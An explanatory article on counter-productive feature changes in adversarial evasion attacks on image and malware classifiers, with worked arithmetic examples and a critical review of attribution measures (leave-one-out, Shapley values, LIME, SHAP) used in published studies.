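# Counter-productive feature changes in adversarial evasion attacks on classifiers

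## What is a counter-productive change in an evasion attack?

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained classifier gives it a wrong label. Most attacks do this through many small changes, each to one feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the presence of a particular system call in a program. Some of these changes can be counter-productive, meaning that they push the classifier away from the answer the attacker wants. The attack can still succeed if the other changes outweigh them. Few researchers have studied counter-productive changes by name, so most of the definitions below come from general work on building and scoring attacks, and the worked example is plain arithmetic.

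### Classifiers and evasion attacks

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image, the features are pixel intensities, while for a program they may be ones and zeros that record which system calls it makes. In a neural network, the raw scores are called logits, and a final softmax step turns them into positive numbers that add up to one and that people read as probabilities. The softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

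In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to an already trained model, unlike in poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early examples to 2004 work on linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could attack neural networks by following the model's gradients, and most of the later literature builds on that discovery.

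An evasion attack can be untargeted, which succeeds if the input receives any wrong label, or targeted, which succeeds only if the input receives a particular wrong label chosen in advance. For example, if an attacker wants a stop sign classified as a parking sign, classifying it as a speed limit sign counts as a failure. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard untargeted attacks as strictly weaker and study only targeted ones.

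An attacker who could change the input without limit would have an easy job, so researchers restrict the size of the perturbation, meaning all the changes together. Carlini and Wagner describe the three usual measures:

- L0 size is the number of features that differ from the original.
- L2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length of the perturbation, which can stay small even when a great many features move a little.
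- L-infinity size is the largest change to any single feature, with no limit on how many features change.

The same change can be small by one measure and large by another. Carlini and Wagner fooled a large image classifier by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is a tiny change in L-infinity terms and a very large one in L0 terms. At the other extreme, the textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that alters only one pixel. For images, the restriction is meant to keep the picture recognisable to a person, whereas malware has to keep working as malware, which none of the three measures guarantees.

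A gradient-based attack uses the model's internals to compute which way to move each feature. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, adds or subtracts the same small amount at each pixel, depending on the sign of the gradient there. A search-based attack tries changes and keeps some of them based on the model's outputs. For example, the one-pixel attack may start from 400 candidate modifications and repeatedly recombine them until one produces a wrong label.

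### The attack margin

To speak of a change as helping or hurting, one needs a quantity that it helps or hurts. The label is too coarse, since it stays fixed through most of an attack and then flips. The attack margin is finer:

attack margin = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the true class)

The true class is the correct label of the original input, which the classifier predicted before the attack. The margin therefore starts below zero, and the attack succeeds when it rises above zero. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines success this way. Inputs with a margin of zero form the boundary between successful and unsuccessful perturbations.

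Attack programs often maximise something other than the margin, most commonly the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the true class. That loss can grow because a dozen wrong classes each gain a little probability, even if none of them comes close to overtaking the true class. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the margin has a direct interpretation in terms of the classifier's decision. This makes it the natural measure for single changes, whatever loss the attack used.

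For a targeted attack, the margin is instead the score of the target class minus the highest score among all the other classes, so the true class matters only if it has that highest score. Suppose the true class scores 3.0, the target 2.0 and a third class 2.5. A change that only raises the third class by 1.0 lifts the untargeted margin from −0.5 to +0.5, so an untargeted attack succeeds. The same change lowers the targeted margin from −1.0 to −1.5. A change can therefore be counter-productive in a targeted attack without pushing the input toward its true class.

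Multiplying every score by ten leaves all labels unchanged but multiplies the margin by ten, so margins from different models are not directly comparable. The sign of a change's effect on the margin stays the same. Whether the scores are logits or probabilities can also matter. The two margins always move in the same direction when there are only two classes, but they can move in opposite directions when there are three. For example, if the logits of the true class and two wrong classes go from 2, 0 and −5 to 2, −0.1 and −0.2, the margin in logits falls from −2 to −2.1, while the margin in probabilities rises from about −0.76 to about −0.71. Anyone who calls a change counter-productive should therefore say which scores they used.

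### Helpful, neutral, counter-productive and removable changes

A change is counter-productive if adding it to a specified subset of the attack's other changes lowers the margin. It is helpful if it raises the margin and neutral if it leaves the margin the same.

A change is removable if the attacker can undo it and the input stays misclassified, which is a separate question from whether the change is counter-productive. Whether it is removable depends on both its own effect and the surplus margin, the amount by which a successful attack exceeds the required margin of zero. With all the other changes in place, a counter-productive change in a successful attack is always removable, because undoing it raises the margin. Neutral changes are also removable, as is any helpful change that contributes less than the surplus. An attack with a large surplus may contain many removable changes that are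 all helpful, so counting removable changes does not measure how many are counter-productive.

The unit of change is also a matter of choice. If an attack succeeds by altering a single feature, that change cannot be counter-productive, because it alone moved the margin from below zero to above it. But a colour pixel consists of three values. Carlini and Wagner count the pixel as one unit when they compute L0 size, even though one of those values may well have moved the wrong way. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) score the perturbation in blocks of 13 by 13 pixels, so a block that helps the attack overall can still contain pixels that hurt it.

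### A linear example

Suppose the margin is a linear function of four features, with weights +2, −1, +0.5 and 0, and starts at −1.0. An attacker who does not know the weights raises every feature by the same amount. Each change moves the margin by that feature's weight times the size of the increase.

| Feature | Weight | Effect of a rise of 0.6 | Effect of a rise of 0.8 | Kind of change | Margin if the attacker undoes only this rise of 0.8 |
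|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +1.2 | +1.6 | helpful | −1.4, not removable |
| 2 | −1 | −0.6 | −0.8 | counter-productive | +1.0, removable |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | helpful | −0.2, not removable |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neutral | +0.2, removable |
| Final margin | | −0.1 | +0.2 | | |

With a rise of 0.6, the attack fails with a margin of −0.1. It fails only because of the second change, without which the margin would be +0.5. With a rise of 0.8, the attack succeeds with a margin of +0.2. The second change still lowers the margin, now by 0.8, but the first and third changes outweigh it.

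A counter-productive change also means the attacker needs a larger perturbation. Raising all four features together works only if the rise exceeds about 0.67. That threshold falls to 0.4 if the attacker leaves the second feature alone, and to about 0.29 if the attacker lowers it while raising the others.

The last column of the table applies when the attacker undoes only one change. Once the attacker has undone the second change, the margin is +1.0, and the attacker can also undo the third because losing its 0.4 still leaves +0.6. The first change alone would be enough to evade the classifier. Of the three changes that the attacker could drop, one was counter-productive, one neutral and one helpful.

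Recording only whether an attack succeeded can hide counter-productive changes. An attacker who raises all four features by 0.8 and another who leaves the second unchanged both succeed, although their margins are +0.2 and +1.0. Failures are just as hard to interpret. The failed attack at 0.6 contained a counter-productive change, but an attacker who raised only the first and third features, by 0.3 each, would also fail, at −0.25, without making one. Attacks are usually summarized by their evasion rate, the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, which averages these yes-or-no results. Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, argue that the rate can therefore give a false sense of an attack's success. That is a little strong, since the input in the example really is misclassified, but the rate does leave out how efficiently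 the attacker achieved this.

Some attackers face the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the whole model, attackers who see only the scores, and attackers who see only the label. The last group learns whether the margin is above zero but not its size, so they can't detect a counter-productive change unless it changes the label.

In a linear model, the sign of weight times change determines whether a change is counter-productive. Raising feature 2 hurt the attack in the example, so lowering it would have helped, regardless of the other three features. Most classifiers that people attack are not linear, and the effect of a change in them depends on context. Suppose the example also had a term equal to twice the product of the rises in features 2 and 4. Raising feature 2 by 0.8 still contributes −0.8 if feature 4 is unchanged. If feature 4 has also risen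 by 0.8, the new term adds 1.28, and the same change to feature 2 contributes +0.48. Because the same change can hurt or help, the definition requires a stated context, and measuring such effects in a neural network takes more than reading off a weight.

### Other names for these changes

The literature sometimes uses similar terms for different ideas. Amich and Eshete use "negative perturbations" for changes that help to maintain the true label. They identify these with an explanation method, which assigns each feature a number for its share in the classifier's output. They count a negative perturbation when a feature the attacker altered points toward the true class in the explanation of the altered input. For targeted attacks, they instead count altered features that point away from the target class. This is close to a counter-productive change, but it depends on the feature's contribution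 after the change, not on how the change affected that contribution. For example, a bright pixel may be strong evidence for the true class until the attacker darkens it, which leaves it as only weak evidence. The change helped the attacker, yet the pixel may still count as a negative perturbation.

*EG-Booster* (2021), a later paper by the same two authors, uses "non-consequential" for something else. Its method explains the original input, before any attack, to find features that already point away from the true class, on the reasoning that an attacker has no need to change them. It then restores these features to their original values one by one, keeping each restoration if the input stays misclassified. In one example, where the attack had turned a handwritten 9 into an 8, this removed 7% of the changes and the image was still classified as an 8. Non-consequential changes in a successful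 attack are therefore a subset of the removable ones. Some may be counter-productive, but others may help the attack by making a feature point even further away from the true class, and the method will undo those too wherever the surplus margin allows.

*Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses "redundant" to mean removable. Its attack targets networks whose units communicate in binary pulses. The attack flips pixels between zero and one, and it accepts a pixel only if a trial flip of that pixel alone does not move the input further from misclassification. Once the input is misclassified, the attack undoes flips in order, weakest first, until undoing one more would restore the true label. The flips it can undo are "redundant" and the rest are "necessary". Since every flip passed the trial, many of the redundant ones probably helped slightly when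 the attack made them.

Xu and colleagues have no category for counter-productive changes. They sort the blocks of a perturbation by whether they mainly suppress the score of the true class, mainly promote the score of the target class, or do both about equally. They compute the two effects separately and replace any negative value with a tiny positive constant, because they consider negative values "insignificant cases for the adversary". A block that raises the true class's score and lowers the target's then looks the same as one that does nothing, and some harmful blocks even look helpful. If a block lowers the true class's score by 0.2 and the target's by 0.5, it reduces the attacker's margin by 0.3 whenever those two classes are the leading ones, but after the replacement its two effects add up to slightly more than 0.2.

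## How can the effect of a single change be measured?

Measuring a change's effect on a neural network's margin means running the network with and without the change, while tracking which other changes are in place. M(S) denotes the attack margin when the attacker makes only the changes in a set S, so M(none) is the margin of the original input and M(all) is the margin of the finished attack. The usual measures are differences or slopes of M. Most come from research on attribution, the scoring of features by explanation methods, and only a few groups have applied them to attacks.

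### Four measures

The simplest measure is the effect of a change made alone:

effect alone of i = M(i) − M(none)

For n changes this takes n + 1 runs of the model, one per change and one for the original input. The leave-one-out effect starts from the finished attack and undoes one change:

leave-one-out effect of i = M(all) − M(all except i)

It also costs n + 1 runs.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Suppose the attacker adds the changes one by one in a random order, and we note how far the margin moves when change i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

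Shapley value of i = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ M(S and i) − M(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other changes, |S| is the number of changes in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those changes come before i. The values of all the changes add up to M(all) − M(none), the total amount the attack moved the margin. An exact calculation requires the margin for all 2ⁿ sets. That takes about a million runs for 20 changes and is infeasible for a whole image, so researchers estimate the values by sampling.

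Gradient times change is much cheaper:

gradient times change for i = (size of change i) × (slope of M with respect to feature i)

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all features at once. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) compares the computation needed for similar explanation methods on an image classifier. Multiplying the input by its gradient took one forward and one backward pass, covering one part of the image at a time took 49 forward passes, and a method based on random masks took 256.

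Estimating a change's effect from the gradient takes little compute because it assumes that the margin changes linearly over the whole change. That is reasonable for a pixel that moves by a few brightness levels out of 255, but not for a feature that jumps from zero to one. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* calls gradients inaccurate for this reason, and its attack uses them only to choose which pixels get a trial flip. On one dataset, adding the trial flips raised the evasion rate from 72% to 75% and cut the mean number of changed pixels from 679 to 568.

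### Two changes, several answers

Suppose an attack consists of two changes, u and v. The margin is −1 with neither, −1.5 with u alone, −0.5 with v alone and +1 with both.

| Measure | Change u | Change v |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Leave-one-out effect | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| Shapley value | +0.5 | +1.5 |

All three rows are correct. On the original input, u lowers the margin by 0.5. After v is applied, u raises the margin by 1.5, and the Shapley value is the average of these two effects. A change is therefore counter-productive only relative to a stated context. An attacker who tests u on the original input will reject it, while one who tries to remove unnecessary changes from the finished attack will find that u is needed.

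Gradient times change can match any of the three rows, depending on where one takes the gradient. Let s and t be the fractions of u and v that the attacker has made so far, and let the margin be −1 − 0.5s + 0.5t + 2st, which matches all four values above. The slope with respect to s is −0.5 + 2t, which is −0.5 at the original input, +1.5 at the finished attack and +0.5 halfway between them. If the margin also curves, gradient times change can match none of the rows. For example, if u alone takes the margin along −1 + s − 1.5s², the margin still ends at −1.5, but its slope at the start is +1, so gradient times change is positive for a change that leaves the attacker 0.5 worse off.

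Likewise, an attacker should sometimes undo a change that has a positive Shapley value. Suppose instead that the margin is −1 with neither change, +0.8 with u alone, +1.0 with v alone and +0.6 with both. The Shapley value of u is +0.7, but its leave-one-out effect is −0.4. The leave-one-out effect of v is −0.2. Each change is counter-productive when the other is present, but undoing both returns the margin to −1. Leave-one-out effects only apply to undoing one change, so the attacker has to measure them again after each removal.

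| Measure | What a negative value establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | The change hurts the attacker when made first | Its effect once other changes are in place |
| Leave-one-out effect | Undoing this change, and no other, would raise the final margin | What happens if the attacker undoes others too |
| Shapley value | The change hurts on average over all orders | Whether undoing it would help the finished attack |
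| Gradient times change | A small enough step in this direction hurts at the chosen input | The effect of the whole change |

### Leave-one-out effects in image attacks

Xu and colleagues measured something very close to leave-one-out effects in targeted attacks on photographs. Scoring regions of 13 by 13 pixels saved them computation, since a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values but only 529 such regions. For each region they restored the original pixels, ran the network again and recorded two differences in logits:

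d₀ = (true-class score with the region restored) − (true-class score in the finished attack)

dₜ = (target-class score in the finished attack) − (target-class score with the region restored)

Let d₀ be the amount by which the region's changes lowered the true class's score, and dₜ the amount by which they raised the target's. Their sum is exactly the leave-one-out effect on the margin if the true class and the target are the two leading classes. The promotion-suppression ratio, log₂(dₜ/d₀), compares the two amounts. A ratio above 1 means the region raised the target more than twice as much as it lowered the true class, and a ratio below −1 means it lowered the true class more than twice as much as it raised the target. In an attack that caused an image of a badger to be classified as a computer, most regions mainly raised the target's score.

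Xu and colleagues replace negative differences with a tiny positive constant, so counter-productive regions vanish from their results. This limits what can be learned from the study's largest measurement. Across 5,000 attacked images, four attack methods and two networks, they correlated the total effect of each region with the L2 size of its perturbation. The correlation was stronger for three attacks that penalise the size of the perturbation than for a repeated fast gradient sign attack, which moves every pixel regardless of how much it matters. It was strongest for the attack with the sparsest perturbations. So when an attack can vary the size of its changes, it tends to make larger ones in regions that help more. But a region where a large change harmed the attack enters the calculation with an effect close to zero, so one can't tell from the correlations whether such regions were rare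 or only slightly harmful. Keeping the signs would have required no extra runs of the network.

### Shapley values for the cost and for the margin

*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies the Shapley value to attacks in two ways that are easy to confuse. Its regional attributions concern the size of the perturbation an attack needs, while its pixel attributions concern the margin.

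For the regional version, they divide an image into a grid of 8 by 8 regions and pick a random set of them. They then run a fresh targeted attack that may change only those regions, and record the L2 or L-infinity size of the resulting change. A region's attribution is the average reduction in this size when the region is added to the set. The printed formula has the opposite sign, so anyone who recomputes the values has to flip it. No attack is possible when no region may be changed, so they enlarge each image by a sixth and always let the attack use the added area. In one picture of a bird, the head and neck had high attributions, so an attack that could not change them would have to change the rest of the image considerably more.

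Some regions have negative values, and Wang and colleagues describe these as regions that increase the attacking cost. These values do not show that a change is counter-productive, because the calculation compares many different attacks, each with its own perturbation, and does not test whether a particular change in a particular attack lowers the margin. The negative values are also a little suspicious. Allowing the attacker to change one more region cannot make the smallest successful perturbation larger, because the attacker can leave that region alone. A negative value must therefore come from sampling error or from the attack program, which may have missed the smallest perturbation or traded size against score.

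The pixel attributions divide the effect of a fixed, finished perturbation among its pixels. This effect is the target class's logit minus the true class's logit, which equals the targeted margin whenever those two classes have the highest logits. A negative attribution means that a pixel's change hurts the attacker on average over contexts. Wang and colleagues use the attributions as a step toward grouping pixels and do not report how many are negative.

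To make the calculation feasible, the method cuts each pixel's change into K equal parts, each small enough for gradient times change to be a good approximation of its effect. It draws random sets of these parts, T of each possible size, computes the gradient with each set applied, and averages the results. Since one backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel, the method needs on the order of n × K × T passes through the network instead of 2ⁿ.

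Wang and colleagues treat the summed slivers as an approximation of the ordinary Shapley value, but the two can differ however many samples one draws. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) shows this with a function that contains the term x₁x₂², where both inputs go from 0 to 1. The term stays at zero unless both inputs change, so the ordinary Shapley value gives each of them half. As the slivers get finer, the shares approach one third and two thirds, because the squared input contributes more along the way. The limit is the average of gradient times change along the straight line from the original input to the changed one, known as integrated gradients. In a heart disease example with three changed features, even the sign differed: equal splitting gave cholesterol +0.0034 of their joint interaction, and slicing gave it −0.0044. A pixel change could therefore be counter-productive by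 one version of the Shapley value and helpful by the other.

Wang and colleagues' best-known result uses the regional attributions. They compared an L2 attack with an L-infinity attack on three image networks and four datasets. The two attacks put their changes in different places. In a photograph of a girl, for example, the L-infinity perturbation covered the whole picture evenly, although the attributions were concentrated on the face. To compare two maps, Wang and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones, so that identical maps score 1. The maps of perturbation size scored between 0.47 and 0.67, and the attribution maps between 0.68 and 0.76. The attacks therefore differed less in which regions mattered than in where the changes were large.

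This evidence is fairly weak. Each figure is an average over only ten images, and two unrelated maps with evenly spread values would score about 0.5. The rescaling also discards the zero point, so the agreement doesn't show whether the attacks share the same negative regions. But the result suggests that the size of a change is a poor indicator of its importance in L-infinity attacks, where most pixels move by a similar amount whether or not they help.

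### Interaction

Two changes interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In the first example, u alone moves the margin by −0.5 and v alone moves it by +0.5, but together they move it by +2, so their interaction is +2. This interaction makes u helpful when combined with v, although u is harmful alone.

Wang and colleagues define interaction for a set of any size. They treat the whole set as a single change, compute its Shapley value, and subtract the Shapley values of its members:

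interaction of S = (Shapley value of S as one change) − (sum of the Shapley values of its members)

They read a positive result as cooperation and a negative one as conflict. Taken literally, though, the formula gives zero for u and v. The pair treated as one change has a value of +2, and the members' own values of +0.5 and +1.5 also add up to +2, because a Shapley value already includes a share of the interaction. The result is still zero if a third change that acts independently is added. *SwitchPatch* (2025), which concerns attacks on physical objects, avoids the problem with a pairwise definition that computes each member's value with the other absent. For u and v that gives 2 − (−0.5 + 0.5), which is the expected +2. This equals the effect of u with v present minus the effect of u with v absent.

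Wang and colleagues used their own definition to group neighbouring pixels into larger components, which usually did not match recognisable parts of the picture. They found a larger share of these components in the foreground when the network had trained on attacked images. For one network and dataset, the share was 90.4%, compared with 55.6% after normal training. They also sorted components by whether removing one changed the true class's score or the target's score more, but like Xu and colleagues, they used absolute values and so discarded the sign. A component that raised the true class's score could therefore be counted as one that lowered it.

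### Recent work in neighbouring fields

Research from 2025 and 2026 offers better tools for these questions, though most of it does not study attacks. Belahcen and Mussard divide the difference in score between two inputs among the features that differ, which is the problem an attack poses. They tried this on a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 7 that differed in 109 pixels. Some pixels received negative contributions, even though all the changes together turned the 1 into a 7. When they copied pixels from the 7 into the 1 in order of ordinary Shapley value, the classifier's probability for a 7 reached one half after five pixels, compared with fourteen when they ordered pixels by the size of the change. This does not contradict the correlation between size and effect that Xu and colleagues found, because both images were natural, whereas an attack tunes the sizes of its changes to the classifier.

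Lei You's method records how an effect varies with context instead of averaging it into one number. It gradually reveals two inputs from a blank start, one with the change and one without, and tracks the difference between the model's scores. Stretches where the difference has the same sign as at the end count as evidence, and stretches with the opposite sign count as contradiction. In a test with 30 image models, some had learned to reverse the effect of an object's colour when the wall behind it changed. The contradiction score had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the label swapped, compared with about −0.04 for the size of the response. If the method were applied to an attack, the final difference would be the leave-one-out effect, and the contradiction score would flag changes like u that hurt in some contexts and help in others.

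Other studies attribute the output to features of the attacked input rather than to the changes. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) computes Shapley values for the data points of a radio signal. As the attack gets stronger, the values fall and more of them turn negative, which shows that the signal as a whole supports the correct classification less. But a point's value can turn negative because of changes to other points, even if the change to that point did nothing or hurt the attack.

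The same caution applies to *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), which examines an image network that averages evidence from many locations. In a targeted attack toward the class "sombrero", the predictions at individual locations flipped over 20 steps until the target outweighed the remaining correct ones. A location that still predicts the true class at the end may have moved toward the target.

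### Inputs unlike the training data

Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values require the model to score inputs that contain some of the changes but not others, and the model was not trained on such mixtures. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) raises the general concern that replacing a feature can create an impossible or nonsensical input, so that the importance score reflects how the model happens to behave on nonsense. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, add that the model's random initial weights can influence its scores on such inputs.

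The problem is milder for attacks on images than for ordinary explanations, which often blank out pixels. Undoing a change restores the original value, so every mixture is at least as close to the original image as the finished attack. The model's response to the mixture directly shows how undoing the change affects that model's margin, however odd the mixture looks. The response is weak evidence only for broader claims, such as that a pixel normally counts in favour of some class.

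Direct tests can also be more reliable than feature attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods, including Shapley-based methods and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the model's change in output from a baseline and treat features separately when they do not interact. It proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, such attributions can be no better than random guessing for telling whether raising a feature will raise the output. Running the model repeatedly on the inputs in question can do better. The theorem concerns small moves around the explained input, not the undoing of a whole attack change, but an attacker deciding whether to undo a change should likewise test it by undoing it and checking the margin.

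Some features obey rules that make many combinations of values impossible. A network traffic record, for example, cannot have TCP flags if the connection uses another protocol. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* that an attribution method gives the same result for two models that agree on all valid records, as long as it queries only valid records. If it also queries invalid ones, the results can differ. In their tests, LIME, a standard explanation method, had a top-1 recovery rate of only 0.064 for the features that an attack had altered. A version that repaired its test records to follow the rules reached 0.152. For such data, it makes more sense to measure the effect of undoing linked changes together, such as those to the protocol and its flags.

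## How many counter-productive changes do successful attacks contain?

Amich and Eshete give the most direct count. In their attacks on eight classifiers, an average of 36% of the altered features supported the true class afterwards, with a range of 4.9% to 60.7% across classifiers. The attacks were simple and used no knowledge of the model, so the average is not an estimate for strong gradient-based attacks. The count also relies on the signs that two explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, assign to features, and these signs are an imperfect guide to whether a change helped or hurt the attack.

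### LIME and SHAP

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a linear model to the classifier's behaviour near that input. It makes many variants of the input by switching off random features, for instance by deleting words from a text, and runs the classifier on each variant. It then looks for the weights w that minimise

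sum over variants z of closeness(z) × [f(z) − w·z′]²

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the class in question, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which features the variant still has. The closeness is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly its influence falls with distance. Features with positive weights support the class, and those with negative weights count against it. If a model predicts flu, sneezing and headache may have positive weights and the absence of fatigue a negative one. LIME can keep explanations readable by giving all but K features a weight of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear fit if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input.

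SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, computes Shapley values with the features of the input as the players. These differ from the Shapley values of an attacker's changes. When a change is absent, the feature has its original value, but when a feature is absent in SHAP, it takes typical values from other data. For a linear model with independent features, the result is

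SHAP value of feature i = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average value of feature i)

The sign therefore depends on whether the feature is above or below its average. Kernel SHAP estimates the values for any classifier using a regression similar to LIME's but weighted differently. Deep SHAP is a faster approximation for neural networks.

### The four metrics

Amich and Eshete explain each attacked input and look only at the features that the attack changed. Let P be the number of changed features, pos(y) the number of them that support class y, and neg(y) the number that count against it. Two metrics describe a single input:

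perturbation error = pos(true class) / P

perturbation precision = ½ × [ (average of pos(y) / P over all wrong classes y) + neg(true class) / P ]

Suppose an attack on a malware file changes ten features, of which four support "malware", five support "benign" and one has zero weight. The error is 0.4. The precision is 0.5, because with only two classes both terms in the brackets are the same. The error and precision don't add up to one because features with zero weight count toward neither.

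The other two metrics summarise a whole set of attacked inputs:

average perturbation error = mean of the perturbation errors

high-correlation rate = (inputs that evade the classifier with a precision above 0.5) / (all attacked inputs)

### Eight classifiers

Five of the classifiers used CuckooTrace, a set of 40,000 Windows programs, half of them malware. Amich and Eshete ran the programs in an isolated environment and recorded 1,549 yes-or-no features: 80 for requests to the operating system, 559 for system files and 910 for code libraries. Two more classifiers used EMBER, a public dataset that describes a million Windows programs by 2,351 features, such as header information and byte frequencies, that can be extracted without running the programs. The last classifier used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits.

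The attacker knew which features the classifier used but nothing else about it. On malware, the attack only added to the features and continued until the label changed to "benign". In CuckooTrace, it only switched features from 0 to 1. On MNIST, it added random noise to the background and left the white strokes of the digit unchanged. Amich and Eshete chose these methods because they were convenient and worked, and they altered the lists of features rather than the programs. They used LIME to explain the malware classifiers and SHAP to explain the digit classifier.

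| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | High-correlation rate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuckooTrace | Neural network | 96% | 6.1% | 34.6% | 33.0% |
| CuckooTrace | Logistic regression | 95% | 21.8% | 35.0% | 38.9% |
| CuckooTrace | Decision tree | 96% | 7.8% | 66.9% | 37.9% |
| CuckooTrace | Random forest | 96% | 18.6% | 36.1% | 60.7% |
| CuckooTrace | Extra trees | 96% | 16.3% | 33.4% | 54.6% |
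| EMBER | LightGBM | 97.3% | 56.1% | 95.0% | 7.5% |
| EMBER | Neural network | 93% | 12.1% | 96.7% | 4.9% |
| MNIST | Neural network | 99.4% | 33.1% | 44.3% | 49.4% |

Random forests, extra trees and LightGBM all combine the outputs of many decision trees.

The average error of 36% depends heavily on the choice of datasets. The CuckooTrace classifiers averaged 45%, the EMBER classifiers 6% and the MNIST classifier 49%, so including more EMBER models would have made the average much lower. The high values are unsurprising for this kind of attack. If about half of the available features count toward "malware", then about half of the features that an attacker adds blindly, without using gradients to choose them, will be counter-productive.

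The error rate is a poor guide to whether an attack works. Attacks on LightGBM had the second-lowest error rate, but the model misclassified only 43.9% of the attacked inputs, whereas attacks on the random forest had the highest error rate and it misclassified 81%. One reason is that the metrics count changes without regard to their size. This may also explain why some attacks on CuckooTrace failed with a precision above 0.5, which Amich and Eshete found unusual. They suggest that a few errors may be enough to spoil an attack, or that the explanations were inaccurate. But an attack can also fail when every change helps, if their combined effect is too small.

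It is unclear whether the averages include failed attacks. The formulas cover all attacked inputs, so the high-correlation rate should never exceed the share of those inputs that the classifier gets wrong. For LightGBM, however, the reported rate is 95.0% and the share is 43.9%. The rate also exceeds the share for the other EMBER classifier. Amich and Eshete probably counted only successful attacks when calculating these two rates, and may have done the same for the average error.

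### Direction of a feature and effect of a change

The perturbation error, like the "negative perturbations" it counts, reflects a feature's support for the true class after the attack and not the effect of the change. In a linear model, let w be the feature's weight toward the true class, x its original value, x′ its value after the attack and r the reference value that the explanation method uses. Then

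support for the true class after the attack = w × (x′ − r)

effect of the change on the true class's score = w × (x′ − x)

The two can have opposite signs. The following examples use a reference of zero and assume that the scores of the wrong classes stay the same.

| Weight | Value before | Value after | Support after the attack | Counts as | Effect on the true class's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
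| +2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.8 | error | −1.2, which helps the attack |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.5 | success | +0.4, which hurts the attack |

In the first row, a very effective change wrongly counts as an error, as with the darkened pixel described earlier. In the second row, the feature still weighs against the true class, but less than before, so a counter-productive change wrongly counts as a success.

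The choice of reference can also reverse the result. If the reference for the first feature were an average of 0.5, its support would be 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2, and the same change would count as a success. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to choices such as this one. For counting counter-productive changes, the natural reference is the original input, r = x. The two formulas are then identical, and SHAP would give the Shapley values of the attacker's changes for the true class's score.

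The problem is much smaller for CuckooTrace, where every changed feature went from 0 to 1. In a linear model, the effect of such a change is the feature's weight w, and its support afterwards is w × (1 − r), which has the same sign as w whenever the reference r is below 1. In a non-linear classifier, the effect and the support may still differ, because LIME averages a feature's influence over variants that lack other features, including ones the attack did not change, while the leave-one-out effect is measured with all other features unchanged. The CuckooTrace figures are therefore reasonable approximations, at least where LIME's fit is good.

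The MNIST figure is harder to interpret because each pixel's support is measured relative to that pixel's average value. Most background pixels are black, so noise raises them from zero, but their averages are above zero wherever other digits have ink. Suppose a pixel has a weight of +1 toward the true class and an average of 0.3, and noise raises it from 0 to 0.2. This raises the true class's score by 0.2, which hurts the attack. But the pixel's measured support is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the change counts as a success.

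MNIST also has ten classes, and the perturbation error depends only on support for the true class. A change that raises the true class's score by 0.2 and the leading wrong class's score by 0.5 can therefore count as an error, even though it increases the attack margin by 0.3. This can't happen with two classes, because whatever supports one counts against the other.

For EMBER, much depends on how LIME was set up. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME's software by default sorts continuous features into four bins and scores membership of a bin. With that setting off, a feature's weight is a local slope, whose sign shows which way the score moves when the feature rises. This is close to what matters for an attack that only raises features. The sign for a bin only shows how values in that bin compare with others. Amich and Eshete do not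 report which setting they used, so the low error rates on EMBER could partly reflect the way LIME scored the features.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that an attribution's sign can mislead even when there is only one feature. They considered functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the signs of the attribution and the slope at x = 1. When xⁿ averaged between 0.5 and 1 over the reference data, the signs disagreed between 25% and 50% of the time. The result holds for SHAP and the other methods their impossibility theorem covers.

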